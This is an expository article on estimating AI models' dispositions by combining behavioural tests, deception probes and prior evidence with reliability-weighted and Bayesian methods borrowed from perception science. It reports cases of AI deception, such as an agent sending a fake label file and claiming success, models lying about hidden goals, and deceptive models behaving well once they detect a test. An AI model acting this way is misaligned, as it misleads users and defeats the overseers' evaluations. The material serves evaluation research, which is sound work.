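# Combining behavioural tests and internal probes to estimate an AI model's dispositions

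## What is being estimated, and from what evidence

Evaluators of large language models want to know how a model tends to act as well as what it can do. For example, they want to know whether it deceives or flatters its users, or pursues a goal its developers never intended. They cannot observe these tendencies directly, so they infer them from the model's behaviour in tests, readings of its internal state, and its history. Perception scientists have a well-studied rule for combining noisy measurements of the same thing, which is to weight each one by its reliability. The simple form of this rule assumes that the measurements have independent errors, which is doubtful when they all come from one model with one training history.

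Suppose a model passes an evaluator's honesty tests, and its score on a deception probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, stays below the alarm threshold. The evaluator wants to know how confident to be that the model is honest, and whether the probe result adds anything to the test result. The answers depend largely on how often a deceptive model would pass the tests and also score below the threshold. The separate track records of the tests and the probe are not enough to determine that rate.

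### Dispositions

A disposition is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of situations. The term comes from philosophy, where the stock example is a glass that would shatter if struck. The glass has this disposition even if nobody ever strikes it, because an object need not actually behave in any particular way to have the dispositions it has, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). Behaviour can also mislead. A glass wrapped in packing material survives the blow, but most people would still call it fragile, and philosophers say that the packing *masks* the disposition. A sturdy object can *mimic* fragility if something else would break it whenever it was struck.

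Both problems arise with language models. A test prompt with a stern demand for honesty may mask a tendency to lie, and a model that misreads an error message and reports success in good faith mimics deception. One philosophical remedy is to specify the conditions, by saying that the glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*. The phrase "stated range of situations" likewise limits a claim about a model's disposition to specified conditions.

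Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally distinguish a system's capabilities, or what it can do, from its dispositions, or what it tends to do. They call dispositions *propensities*. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the most productive allocation but repeatedly produce a worse one because of a bias about age or gender.

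A single act does not establish a disposition either. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent told to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the return label to a friend. The label file was unreadable, so the agent wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. This was clearly deception. To learn how often agents deceive, the researchers ran nine models through 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps, each with some built-in pressure to misreport, and had a language model judge the agents' reports against the log of what they had seen and done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived in 114 of the 459 runs that the judge could decide, or 25%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 59 of 466, or 13%, and its Claude Opus 5 in none of 472.

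### A rate, or a yes-or-no hypothesis

Percentages like these estimate θ, the share of the stated situations in which the model deceives. The evaluator wants a best guess at θ and a margin of error. θ depends on the situations as well as the model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that a single summary rate shifts with the mix of situations in the benchmark, and AgentDecept contains a small example. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived after a notice from an apparent authority at the start. When the same notice arrived at turn two, the model deceived in 12 of 23 decided runs. Some of that drop is probably chance, since the researchers had picked tasks in which the model had already deceived. Still, a benchmark with more late notices could well yield a lower θ for the same model.

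Some evidence suggests that a tendency is more than an artefact of one benchmark. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion, and estimated how far each model had moved. The estimates predicted behaviour on tasks that weren't used to make them. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because tendencies induced by a prompt are probably easier to detect than those a model picked up in training.

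The estimate can also be the probability that a hypothesis is true, such as a 10% probability that the model has a hidden goal. A rate cannot replace this probability, because a model might act on its hidden goal only when a rare opportunity comes up. In that case, θ on ordinary tasks is zero even though the hypothesis is true. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this problem by defining two hypotheses about a model as behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they both assign the same probability to each possible set of test results. More of the same testing cannot distinguish them, though the models they describe may act quite differently elsewhere.

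### Three kinds of evidence

A cue is any measurement that carries information about the disposition. In perception science, for example, sight and touch each supply a cue to an object's size. Evaluators of language models can use three kinds of cue.

A *behavioural test* uses only the model's outputs. AgentDecept is one example. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran another in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They gave 25 models about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, sampled 20 answers to each, and measured the share that recommended, for instance, acting impulsively rather than cautiously. When asked about themselves, models often endorsed thinking before acting, but they then advised people to act on impulse, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing what a model does.

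*Context evidence* is what the evaluator knows apart from testing this model: how its developer trained it, how its predecessors behaved, and how it has behaved in use. For example, an evaluator about to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might know that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 15% of its decided AgentDecept runs. A rate near 15% would be a reasonable first guess for the new model, but a bad one, since Zhang and colleagues found 1.7%. Training history can be stronger evidence than a predecessor's behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), a study of deception probes, counts a model as believing a statement if it does well on training data and could only do so by absorbing the statement.

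A *probe* is a classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes, for each token, a long list of numbers, which the later layers use to produce the next token. Those numbers are the activations. A linear probe takes one such list, h, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results, and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

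score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To find the weights w and the constant b, researchers collect responses they know to be honest or deceptive, run the model over them, and record the activations. They use logistic regression to adjust the weights until the honest examples score near 0 and the deceptive ones near 1. They then fix the weights, choose a threshold, and apply the probe to new text. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, using pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive for one training set and simple role-plays for another. They tested the probes on cases such as the model concealing insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but they judged this performance too weak for a robust defence.

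The labels limit what a probe can learn. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that if the true answer in every training example is also the answer the task prescribes, a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer fit the data equally well. Researchers could not tell from the training scores which one they had built.

*Model organisms* show most clearly what a probe can add to a behavioural test. These are models that researchers train to have a known disposition so that they can check detection methods against them. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though one of them has it and is lying. The denials are the same, so no reader of the transcripts could tell which were lies. A probe that was more complex than a linear one and used many layers and tokens at once flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

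### How far a result should move the estimate

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the disposition is present divided by its probability if the disposition is absent. In the experiment just described, a flag has a ratio of 0.94/0.03, or about 31, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.06/0.97, or about 0.06. The denial has a ratio of 1 because both organisms give it, so it is no evidence either way. Behavioural equivalence means that every result the evaluation could produce has a ratio of 1.

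Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new probability, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A 10% suspicion of a hidden goal is odds of 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by 31, to 31 to 9, a probability of 78%. No flag lowers the probability to about 0.7%. These figures come from two organisms in one experiment, so an evaluator with a new model has to argue that they apply there too. The result also doesn't have to be a yes or no. *Likelihood ratios of quantitative laboratory results in medical diagnosis* similarly examines how much a blood test reading at double the usual cut-off should change a doctor's suspicion of thrombosis.

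Papers on probes usually report *AUROC* instead, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an evaluator has to pick one. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 19% of the deceptive runs.

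Likelihood ratios also show how *evaluation awareness*, a model's stated or purely internal recognition that it is being tested, can make a test uninformative. Suppose honest models pass a certain test 90% of the time and deceptive ones pass 30% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for deception. If deceptive models learn to spot the test and behave well in it, they too might pass 90% of the time. The ratio would then be 1, and a pass would no longer help distinguish deceptive models from honest ones. Philosophers of dispositions have imagined a similar case, in which a device senses when something is about to touch a live wire and temporarily makes the wire dead.

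For a quantity such as θ, the evaluator also needs to know how large a cue's errors are. *Reliability* is one divided by the variance of those errors, as Landy, Banks and Knill (2011) define it for the senses in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*. A cue whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a reliability of 1/4, and one with a standard deviation of 4 has a reliability of 1/16. Reliability does not measure *bias*, an error that stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, classes bias as systematic error. Averaging many repeats reduces the scatter but not the bias. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, warns that there is no reason to expect the more reliable cue to be the less biased one, so weighting cues by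 reliability can give an answer that is more precise but further from the truth.

### Independent errors and shared ones

If two thermometers of different makes hang in a room at exactly 20 degrees and one reads 20.4, that gives no hint whether the other will read high or low. But if a single thermometer reads about two degrees high, unknown to its owner, two readings from it in the same room might be 22.1 and 21.9, which agree closely but are both wrong. Anyone who knew the true temperature and saw the first reading would expect the second to be high as well.

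The two thermometers' errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true value is fixed, knowing one error gives no information about the other. Philosophers use the same condition for witnesses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, two testimonies are independent if the fact they report "screens off" any other link between them. Under that condition, an evaluator may multiply the likelihood ratios. If two witnesses each have a ratio of 1, their agreement therefore provides no evidence, because their combined ratio is also 1.

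None of this means that good cues are uncorrelated. As a room warms and cools over a week, two sound thermometers rise and fall together, because both follow the temperature. A good test and a good probe, applied to many models, should likewise both score the deceptive ones high. That correlation comes from the disposition, and an evaluator wants as much of it as possible. The harm comes from *error correlation*, the correlation between two cues' errors with the true disposition held fixed. Write each score as the truth plus an error, x₁ = θ + e₁ and x₂ = θ + e₂. If the errors are unrelated to θ, then

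Cov(x₁, x₂) = Var(θ) + Cov(e₁, e₂)

and the scores alone reveal only the sum. Suppose that in one family of models θ has a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points) and each cue has an error variance of 1, with nothing shared. The scores correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. In another family θ has a variance of 1, each error has a variance of 4, and the errors have a covariance of 3. The scores correlate at (1 + 3)/5, which is 0.8 again, and this time most of the agreement is shared error. To tell the two situations apart the evaluator needs cases where the truth is known independently, and model organisms are the obvious supply.

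To use invented numbers, suppose the evaluator with the honest-looking model starts with a 10% probability that it has a deceptive disposition. Honest models pass the test 90% of the time and deceptive ones 30%, and the probe stays below its threshold at the same two rates. The pass lowers the probability to 3.6%. If the errors are independent, a probe score below the threshold lowers it again to 1.2%. But the deceptive models that pass the test may mostly be the ones the probe misses. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this pattern in medicine, where a follow-up test is less sensitive among people the initial test has cleared if the two tests are positively dependent. Suppose the probe misses 30% of deceptive models overall but 80% of those that have passed the test. After a pass, a score below the threshold is then 0.8/0.9 times as likely from a deceptive model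 as from an honest one, so it lowers the probability only from 3.6% to 3.2%, even though the probe's overall error rates are unchanged.

One way to express the loss is the *effective number of cues*, the number of independent cues that would carry the same information as the correlated ones. Two readings with identical errors have an effective number of one. Repeating a test does not by itself avoid the loss. According to *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, repeats converge on the right diagnosis as long as they remain conditionally independent. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that, even on dilemmas where people were evenly divided, an average of more than 91% of a model's 20 answers favoured the same action. Twenty answers to one dilemma are little better than one answer as evidence of the model's tendency across dilemmas in general.

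A behavioural test and a probe can make the same errors even though one uses text and the other uses activations. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* accepts conditional independence only for diagnostic tests that rest on different biology, such as visible tissue damage and a PCR test. In AgentDecept, the test and the probe are less separate than the difference between text and activations suggests. The probe reads the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replays the agents' transcripts, and most of the probe's labels for real transcripts come from the same language-model judge that produces the behavioural deception rates. If that judge mistakes a certain kind of evasive report for an honest one, the behavioural score will miss it, and a probe trained on the judge's labels will probably miss it too.

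## How to combine cues whose errors are independent

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate θ, the percentage of a stated range of situations in which a model deceives. A behavioural test gives an estimate of 20%, with errors whose standard deviation is 10 percentage points. An estimate based on a probe is 35%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Both estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent. The numbers are invented but plausible. If the true rate were 20%, for example, the result of a test of 16 independent tasks would have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

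The best estimate lies somewhere between 20, the result from the test alone, and 27.5, the plain average of the test and the probe. Using the test alone ignores whatever information the probe adds, while the plain average gives the noisier cue as much weight as the better one. The evaluator can find the best estimate with a little algebra.

### The weighted average

Write the test score as x₁ = θ + e₁ and the probe-based estimate as x₂ = θ + e₂, where the errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂². Give the test a weight w and the probe the remainder:

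estimate = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

Because the weights sum to one, this estimate is unbiased whatever w is. The choice of w affects only the scatter. Multiplying an error by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add, so

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero, which means that 2wσ₁² = 2(1 − w)σ₂², and therefore

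w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities, 1/σ₁² and 1/σ₂². Each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. Putting this w back into the formula for the variance gives 1/(r₁ + r₂), so the reliability of the combined estimate is simply the sum of the two.

Landy and colleagues state the rule for any number of cues and trace it to a 1937 paper by the statistician W. G. Cochran. If the errors are Gaussian (follow a bell curve), no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance. Otherwise, the rule still gives the best weighted average, but a more complicated formula may do better.

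In the example, the test has a reliability of 1/100, or 0.0100, and the probe 1/225, or 0.0044. The weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and the estimate is 24.6. The reliabilities sum to 0.0144, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 8.3.

That is a modest improvement on the test's 10. Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, stress how fast the possible gain shrinks as the cues become unequal. The formula gives these figures:

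| Worse cue's standard deviation, as a multiple of the better cue's | Weight on the better cue | Fall in standard deviation compared with the better cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 2% |

So a probe that is three times as noisy as the test is barely worth adding, at least for this purpose. The weights also don't have to be exact, because the combined standard deviation barely changes near the best weights. The plain average of 27.5 has a standard deviation of 9.0, which is worse than the 8.3 from the best weights but better than the test alone. Equal weights are worse than using the better cue alone only when one cue's standard deviation is more than about 1.7 times the other's.

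### The same answer from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule leads to the same formula. For each candidate value of θ, the evaluator can calculate how probable the test score would be if that value were true. With Gaussian errors, this probability is proportional to exp(−r₁(x₁ − θ)²/2). Statisticians call this function of θ the test's likelihood function. It is a bell curve centred on 20, and the probe's likelihood function is a wider bell curve centred on 35.

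When the errors are independent, the likelihood of both results together is the product of the two. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives

−½ [ r₁(x₁ − θ)² + r₂(x₂ − θ)² ]

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms in θ turns this into

−½ (r₁ + r₂)(θ − m)² + a constant, where m = (r₁x₁ + r₂x₂) / (r₁ + r₂)

The product is therefore another bell curve, with the weighted average as its centre and 1/(r₁ + r₂) as its variance. Bayes' rule multiplies this curve by the *prior*, which describes how plausible each value of θ was before the results. If the prior is flat, meaning every value was equally plausible, it leaves the curve unchanged, so the mean of the resulting *posterior* distribution is 24.6.

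Now suppose the evaluator does have some idea of θ in advance, and expresses it as a bell curve with mean x₀ and reliability r₀. This adds a third term of exactly the same form to the exponent. The prior enters the average as one more cue:

estimate = (r₀x₀ + r₁x₁ + r₂x₂) / (r₀ + r₁ + r₂)

The evaluator can also include context evidence as a prior. Suppose similar models have averaged 10, and the evaluator gives that figure a standard deviation of 20 points as a guess for a new model. The prior then gets a weight of 0.15, which moves the estimate from 24.6 to 22.5 and reduces its standard deviation from 8.3 to 7.7. If the evaluator instead gives the prior a standard deviation of 5, its weight rises to 0.73 and the estimate falls to 13.9.

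Confidence of that kind can lead to a large error. Suppose the evaluator who expected GPT-6 Astra to match its predecessor's 15% had been sure of that figure to within 5 points, and had then run a small test with a standard deviation of 10. Even if the test had given the same 1.7% that AgentDecept found, the combined estimate would have been 12.3%. The same prior would hardly have mattered if the test had included several hundred runs. Landy and colleagues describe a similar effect in vision, where an observer who expects surfaces to be flat sees them as flatter than they are, especially when the other cues are unreliable.

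The Bayesian version also works when a bell curve describes the errors poorly. For example, a bell curve doesn't fit a test score of 2% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because a percentage cannot fall below zero. The evaluator can still multiply the two likelihood functions point by point, whatever their shape, but the result will no longer be a simple weighted average.

### Height by sight and touch

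The formula is mathematical, so it holds whether or not people's senses follow it. The perception experiments are useful to an evaluator mainly for their method, which is to measure each cue's reliability separately, predict the combined estimate from those measurements, and then check the prediction.

Ernst and Banks (2002) did this for people judging the height of a raised ridge, about 55 mm tall, by sight and touch. A mirror hid the observer's hand and reflected a three-dimensional random-dot image of the ridge. Two force-feedback devices, one on the index finger and one on the thumb, pushed back as a solid ridge would. The experimenters could therefore set the seen and felt heights separately. They could also make sight less reliable by shifting the dots randomly in depth, over a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 3 cm step between the ridge and its background.

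Observers judged height by sight alone and by touch alone, both before and after the trials that combined the two senses. In each single-sense trial, an observer saw or felt two ridges, one after the other for one second each, and chose the taller. One ridge was always 55 mm high. The threshold is roughly how much taller the other ridge had to be for observers to pick it 84% of the time. Since each choice compares two noisy estimates, the threshold is √2 times the standard deviation of one estimate. It was about 8.5% of the ridge's height for touch, while for sight it rose from 4% with no added noise to 20% with the most noise.

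These thresholds determine the predicted weights, because the √2 cancels:

weight of sight = (touch threshold)² / [(sight threshold)² + (touch threshold)²]

*A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration* (Ernst, 2006) gives the predicted weights of sight at the four noise levels as 0.78, 0.75, 0.48 and 0.16.

To find the weights that people actually used, Ernst and Banks had the four observers see and feel the ridges at the same time. Each trial compared two ridges. The seen and felt heights of the first could differ by up to 6 mm, while those of the second were equal and varied together from trial to trial. Ernst and Banks looked for the height at which the second ridge seemed as tall as the first. If a ridge that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems equal to one that both looks and feels 56.7 mm tall, the weight of sight is (56.7 − 52)/(58 − 52), or 0.78. The observers got no feedback,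 and none noticed the conflicts. The noise in the image also changed at random between trials, so they could not have settled on one set of weights in advance. Their weights were nevertheless close to the predictions, with sight dominating when the image was clean and touch when it was noisiest.

Ernst points out that a person can show the correct weights without averaging the cues. Someone who relied on sight in 78% of trials and touch in the rest would show the same overall weights, but switching gives none of the precision gained by averaging. In the evaluator's example, relying on the test 69% of the time and the probe 31% of the time gives a standard deviation of 11.8, which is worse than using the test every time.

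The stronger check is therefore whether the threshold falls when both cues are present. If reliabilities add, then

1/(combined threshold)² = 1/(sight threshold)² + 1/(touch threshold)²

At the 133% noise level, where sight and touch were about equally reliable, this predicts a combined threshold of about 6%, compared with 8.5% for touch alone. Ernst and Banks found combined thresholds similar to those predicted at all four noise levels.

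### Weighting by reliability without the full benefit

Other experiments have matched the statistical optimum less closely. Rosas, Wagemans and colleagues (2005), in *Texture and haptic cues in slant discrimination*, asked people to judge the slant of a surface by sight and touch. They varied the reliability of sight by changing the surface's texture, since people judge slant better from some textures than others. People generally gave a cue more weight when it was more reliable, as they should, but their combination of the two cues fell short of the optimum.

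Rosas, Wichmann and colleagues (2003) chose touch because an earlier test with texture and motion had also failed to fit the model, and they suspected that these two visual cues were not independent. Sight and touch seemed more likely to be independent, and it is not settled why they also failed to fit. Plaisier, van Dam and colleagues (2014) give two possible explanations in *Exploration mode affects visuohaptic integration of surface orientation*. The observers had looked with one eye, so they may have seen the surface at a different depth from where they felt it. They had also traced the surface with one moving finger, while the image showed all of it at once. Plaisier and colleagues tested the second explanation on ten people. Sight and touch combined optimally when people explored the surface in the same way with both, either by sweeping across it or by sampling two places at once, and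 suboptimally when they explored it differently with each.

Arnold, Petrie and colleagues (2019), in *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, also found a shortfall. Using sight and hearing together improved people's judgements of a stimulus's location and its rate over time by less than the rule predicts. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, 30 people judged weight by sight and touch. Their combined judgements were less noisy than those from each person's better cue, but noisier than the optimum. Rosas and Wichmann, in *Cue combination is sensitive to the reliability of cues*, conclude that people respond to reliability by rule of thumb, and that optimal combination does not hold in general. Landy and colleagues see more support for optimal combination in the wider literature, at least when the conflicts between cues are small.

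Part of the disagreement may arise because the optimum is hard to detect. In a preregistered study, *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation* (Meijer, Veselič and colleagues, 2019), 36 people located sounds and flashes matched for reliability. Their precision improved about as much as the rule predicts, yet they relied on sight more than the rule prescribes. Both findings can be true because precision changes little near the optimal weights. With two equally reliable cues, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.5 raise the standard deviation by only 2%. Different strategies can also produce similar gains. In *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, Jones (2016) notes that a 25% gain in sensitivity from a second cue is consistent with seven of the models he compares.

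If a combined score beats both the behavioural test and the probe on model organisms, both cues probably contributed, but the weights could still be some way from optimal. The evaluator also has to compare the score with the better cue for each kind of case. Scheller and Nardini show that experimenters who compare combined performance with the cue that is better *on average* can find a benefit where nobody combined anything, because some people were using the other cue. Likewise, if tests are better at detecting flattery and probes are better at detecting hidden goals, a procedure that used the better cue for each would beat either cue overall without combining them.

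An evaluator can still use the formula despite the human shortfalls, because an evaluator can calculate the weights. But two of the suspected causes of these shortfalls, cues on mismatched scales and cues that are not independent, violate the formula's assumptions, and calculating the weights does not prevent either.

### Yes-or-no hypotheses

Some questions about a model have no θ to estimate, such as whether it has a particular hidden goal. Here the evaluator multiplies likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

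log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(test's likelihood ratio) + log(probe's likelihood ratio)

There are no separate weights to set, because the size of each logarithm already reflects how informative the result is.

Suppose a test flags 80% of models that have the disposition and a probe flags 90% of them, and each also flags 10% of models without it. The evaluator starts with a 5% probability that the model has the disposition, and both results are clean. A clean test has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. A clean probe result has one of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. In logarithms to base 10, the sum is

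−1.28 − 0.65 − 0.95 = −2.88

or odds of about 1 to 770, which is a probability of 0.13%. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 10,000 models, 500 would have the disposition, and the test would miss 100 of them. The probe would miss 10 of those 100. Of the 9,500 models without the disposition, 7,695 would come out clean on both. So 10 of the 7,705 clean models have the disposition.

The other possible results, from the same 5% starting point, are less comfortable:

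| Test | Probe | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.025 | 0.13% |
| flag | clean | 0.89 | 4.5% |
| clean | flag | 2 | 9.5% |
| flag | flag | 72 | 79% |

When the behavioural test flags the model but the probe does not, the two results nearly cancel, and the evaluator's estimate stays close to what it was before. Even when both flag the model, there is about a one in five chance that it lacks the disposition, because the disposition is rare.

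The two versions of the rule are closely related. Suppose that θ is 10 for every honest model and 40 for every deceptive one, and that the cues have the same Gaussian errors as before. The natural logarithm of one cue's likelihood ratio is then

r × (40 − 10) × (x − 25)

where x is the cue's score and 25 is the midpoint between the two groups. The reliability r appears again, as a multiplier on how far the score lies from the midpoint. The test score of 20 contributes −1.50 and the probe's 35 contributes +1.33. They sum to −0.17, a likelihood ratio of 0.85, so the evidence is almost neutral. This agrees with the weighted average of 24.6, which lies just below the midpoint.

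Reducing each score to clean or flagged loses some of this information. With both thresholds at 25, the test score is clean and the probe score is flagged, which gives a combined likelihood ratio of 0.38. That looks like moderate evidence of honesty, but only because the thresholds hide how close the test score was to 25. It is better to use the actual scores when they are available and their distribution in each group is known.

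### What the formula assumes

The weighted average relies on five assumptions: the cues are on a common scale, they are unbiased, they measure the same quantity, the evaluator knows their reliabilities, and their errors are independent. Perception scientists can investigate all five because they control the stimulus. Ernst and Banks, for example, knew the height of each ridge because they had set it. An evaluator rarely knows a model's true disposition, so has much less to check the assumptions against.

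Even in perception, cues may need converting to a common scale before they can be combined. Hearing locates a sound relative to the head, while vision locates a light relative to the eye, so combining them requires an estimate of where the eyes are pointing. Landy and colleagues warn that treating such a conversion as exact ignores its error. A linear probe's score also has to be converted into a rate of deception, presumably by comparing probe scores with known rates in other models. The probe's standard deviation of 15 should include the uncertainty of that conversion.

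A cue's bias shifts the combined estimate in proportion to the cue's weight. If the probe-based estimate is 12 points too high, the average is 3.7 points too high, but the calculated standard deviation is still 8.3. Landy and colleagues give the example of a person whose spectacles add 20 degrees to the apparent slant of every surface. A level surface seems to slant by 20 degrees when the person only sees it, 0 when they only feel it, and 10 when they do both, assuming equal weights.

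Experimenters can detect such a mismatch by having people match a surface they judge from one cue with a surface they judge from another. Perceptual systems also correct for it. In one experiment that Landy and colleagues describe, people wore a distorting lens over one eye for six days, during which level surfaces came to look level again. But even in perception, Landy and colleagues think it is generally impossible to show that the observer's separate internal estimates are unbiased relative to the truth, because researchers see only the final judgement, which may have picked up biases of its own. It is easier to show that cues agree, but agreement does not rule out a shared bias.

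In perception experiments, whether two cues measure the same quantity depends partly on where the experimenter places the objects. Landy and colleagues cite a study in which people stopped combining sight and touch when the object they saw and the object they felt were in different places. An experimenter can't separate a model's dispositions in space like this. If the test measures how often a model deceives its users and the probe responds to any text about deception, then the combined estimate of 24.6 doesn't correspond to any meaningful quantity. A large gap between the cues can be a sign that they measure different things, though here the 15-point gap is less than the 18 points that independent errors would typically produce.

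Accurate reliabilities matter more than the flat curve may suggest. Suppose the probe's true standard deviation is 30 but the evaluator believes it is 15. The weights of 0.69 and 0.31 then give an estimate with a standard deviation of 11.5, which is worse than the test alone, while the evaluator reports a standard deviation of 8.3. Small samples can cause errors of this kind, and so can the formula used to calculate reliability. AgentDecept recorded no deception by Claude Opus 5 in 472 decided runs, and the textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero for that result. An evaluator who accepted that zero would assign the test infinite reliability and ignore any probe.

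Even perception scientists, who can run thousands of trials, have trouble measuring how reliable a cue is. Todd, Christensen and Guckes argue that thresholds for judging slant reflect systematic biases and irrelevant features of the image as well as variance. Noise that enters after the cues are combined also inflates both single-cue measurements and makes the predicted weights too equal. *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making* raises the concern that people may use a different part of the display when they have two cues than when they have one, so that the single-cue reliabilities no longer apply. An evaluator risks a similar problem by measuring a probe's errors on one kind of transcript and then using the probe on another.

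Experimenters can do more to ensure independence than to ensure the rule's other assumptions. Ernst and Banks added noise only to the image, so vision and touch could not have shared that noise. If the remaining errors had been strongly correlated, the combined thresholds should have been higher than the rule predicted. In the yes-or-no version, independence has to hold separately among models with the disposition and among those without it. The 0.13% is therefore too low if the probe tends to miss the same models as the test. When Gaussian errors are correlated, a weighted average is still the best estimate, but its weights must account for the correlation.

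For all five assumptions, the evaluator's closest substitute for a ridge of known height is a model organism, but these are expensive, so a study may have only a handful. With ten of them, a measured standard deviation of 15 for the probe's errors would be compatible with a true value from about 10 to 27. The probe may also make different errors on models that nobody trained to deceive.

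## How far to trust a behavioural test

To combine a behavioural test with other cues, an evaluator needs an estimate of θ from the test and the standard deviation of that estimate's error. The estimate comes from counting answers, but the textbook formula for its standard deviation covers only sampling noise, the chance variation in the model's answers. It leaves out error from the choice of prompts, the judge's mistakes, and any difference between how the model behaves in tests and in use.

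### From counts to a rate

Suppose a model gives 3 deceptive answers in 200 runs, a rate of 1.5%. The textbook standard error is 0.86 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from −0.2% to 3.2%, which includes impossible negative rates. For Claude Opus 5's 472 clean runs, the same formula gave a standard error of zero.

Bayes' rule avoids both problems. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, describe the evaluator's knowledge of a rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. If the model deceives r times in n runs, the rule turns one Beta distribution into another:

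Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + r, β + n − r)

The mean of the new distribution is (α + r)/(α + β + n), so α and β act like counts of earlier deceptive and honest runs. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), is equivalent to one imaginary run of each kind. After 3 deceptive answers in 200, it becomes Beta(4, 198), which has a mean of 2.0%, a standard deviation of 0.98 points, and 95% of its probability between 0.5% and 4.3%. For Claude Opus 5 the result is Beta(1, 473), with a mean and standard deviation of about 0.2% each, so the test's reliability is high but no longer infinite.

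The prior can also include context evidence. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which estimates success rates in a similar way, allows either a uniform prior or one based on what evaluators already know about the model. If similar models have deceived 10% of the time, an evaluator might count that as 20 earlier runs, using a Beta(2, 18) prior, which raises the estimate from 2.0% to 2.3%. Counting it as 200 runs raises the estimate to 5.8%.

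Kher and colleagues estimate a separate rate for each prompt, which matters when a behaviour is concentrated in a few of them. The 200 runs might be 10 runs on each of 20 prompts, with all three deceptive answers coming from one prompt. The model would then have deceived in 30% of the runs on that prompt and in none of the others. An evaluator can use the per-prompt distributions to calculate the average rate, the rate on the worst prompt, or the number of prompts above some threshold.

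Flat priors inflate the estimate here, though. Twenty of them, one per prompt, add 20 imaginary deceptive runs and 20 imaginary honest ones, so the estimated average becomes 23/240, or 9.6%. For a rare behaviour, the prior for each prompt should put most of its weight near zero.

The same distributions can guide which prompt to run next. To estimate how many prompts passed a threshold, Kher and colleagues always chose the prompt likely to reduce their uncertainty most, and needed 43–44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks. The method helped little on a set of harmful requests, because the model treated nearly all of them alike. It would probably also help little on a deception test in which almost every answer is honest.

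### Prompts and judges

The posterior for a set of prompts applies to those prompts, which are only a sample of the stated range of situations. Repeated runs of one prompt also tend to give the same answer. If N is the total number of runs, n the number per prompt, and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same prompt, then

variance of the average = θ(1 − θ)/N × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 10 runs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the term in square brackets is 5.5. The 200 runs therefore give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the standard deviation rises from 0.98 to 2.3 points. Running each prompt 1,000 times would only reduce it to 2.2. Running 200 different prompts once each would bring it back to 0.98, so an evaluator who can do only a fixed number of runs should usually spread them over more prompts. This helps only if the new prompts cover the stated range and are not variations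 on one person's idea of what deception looks like.

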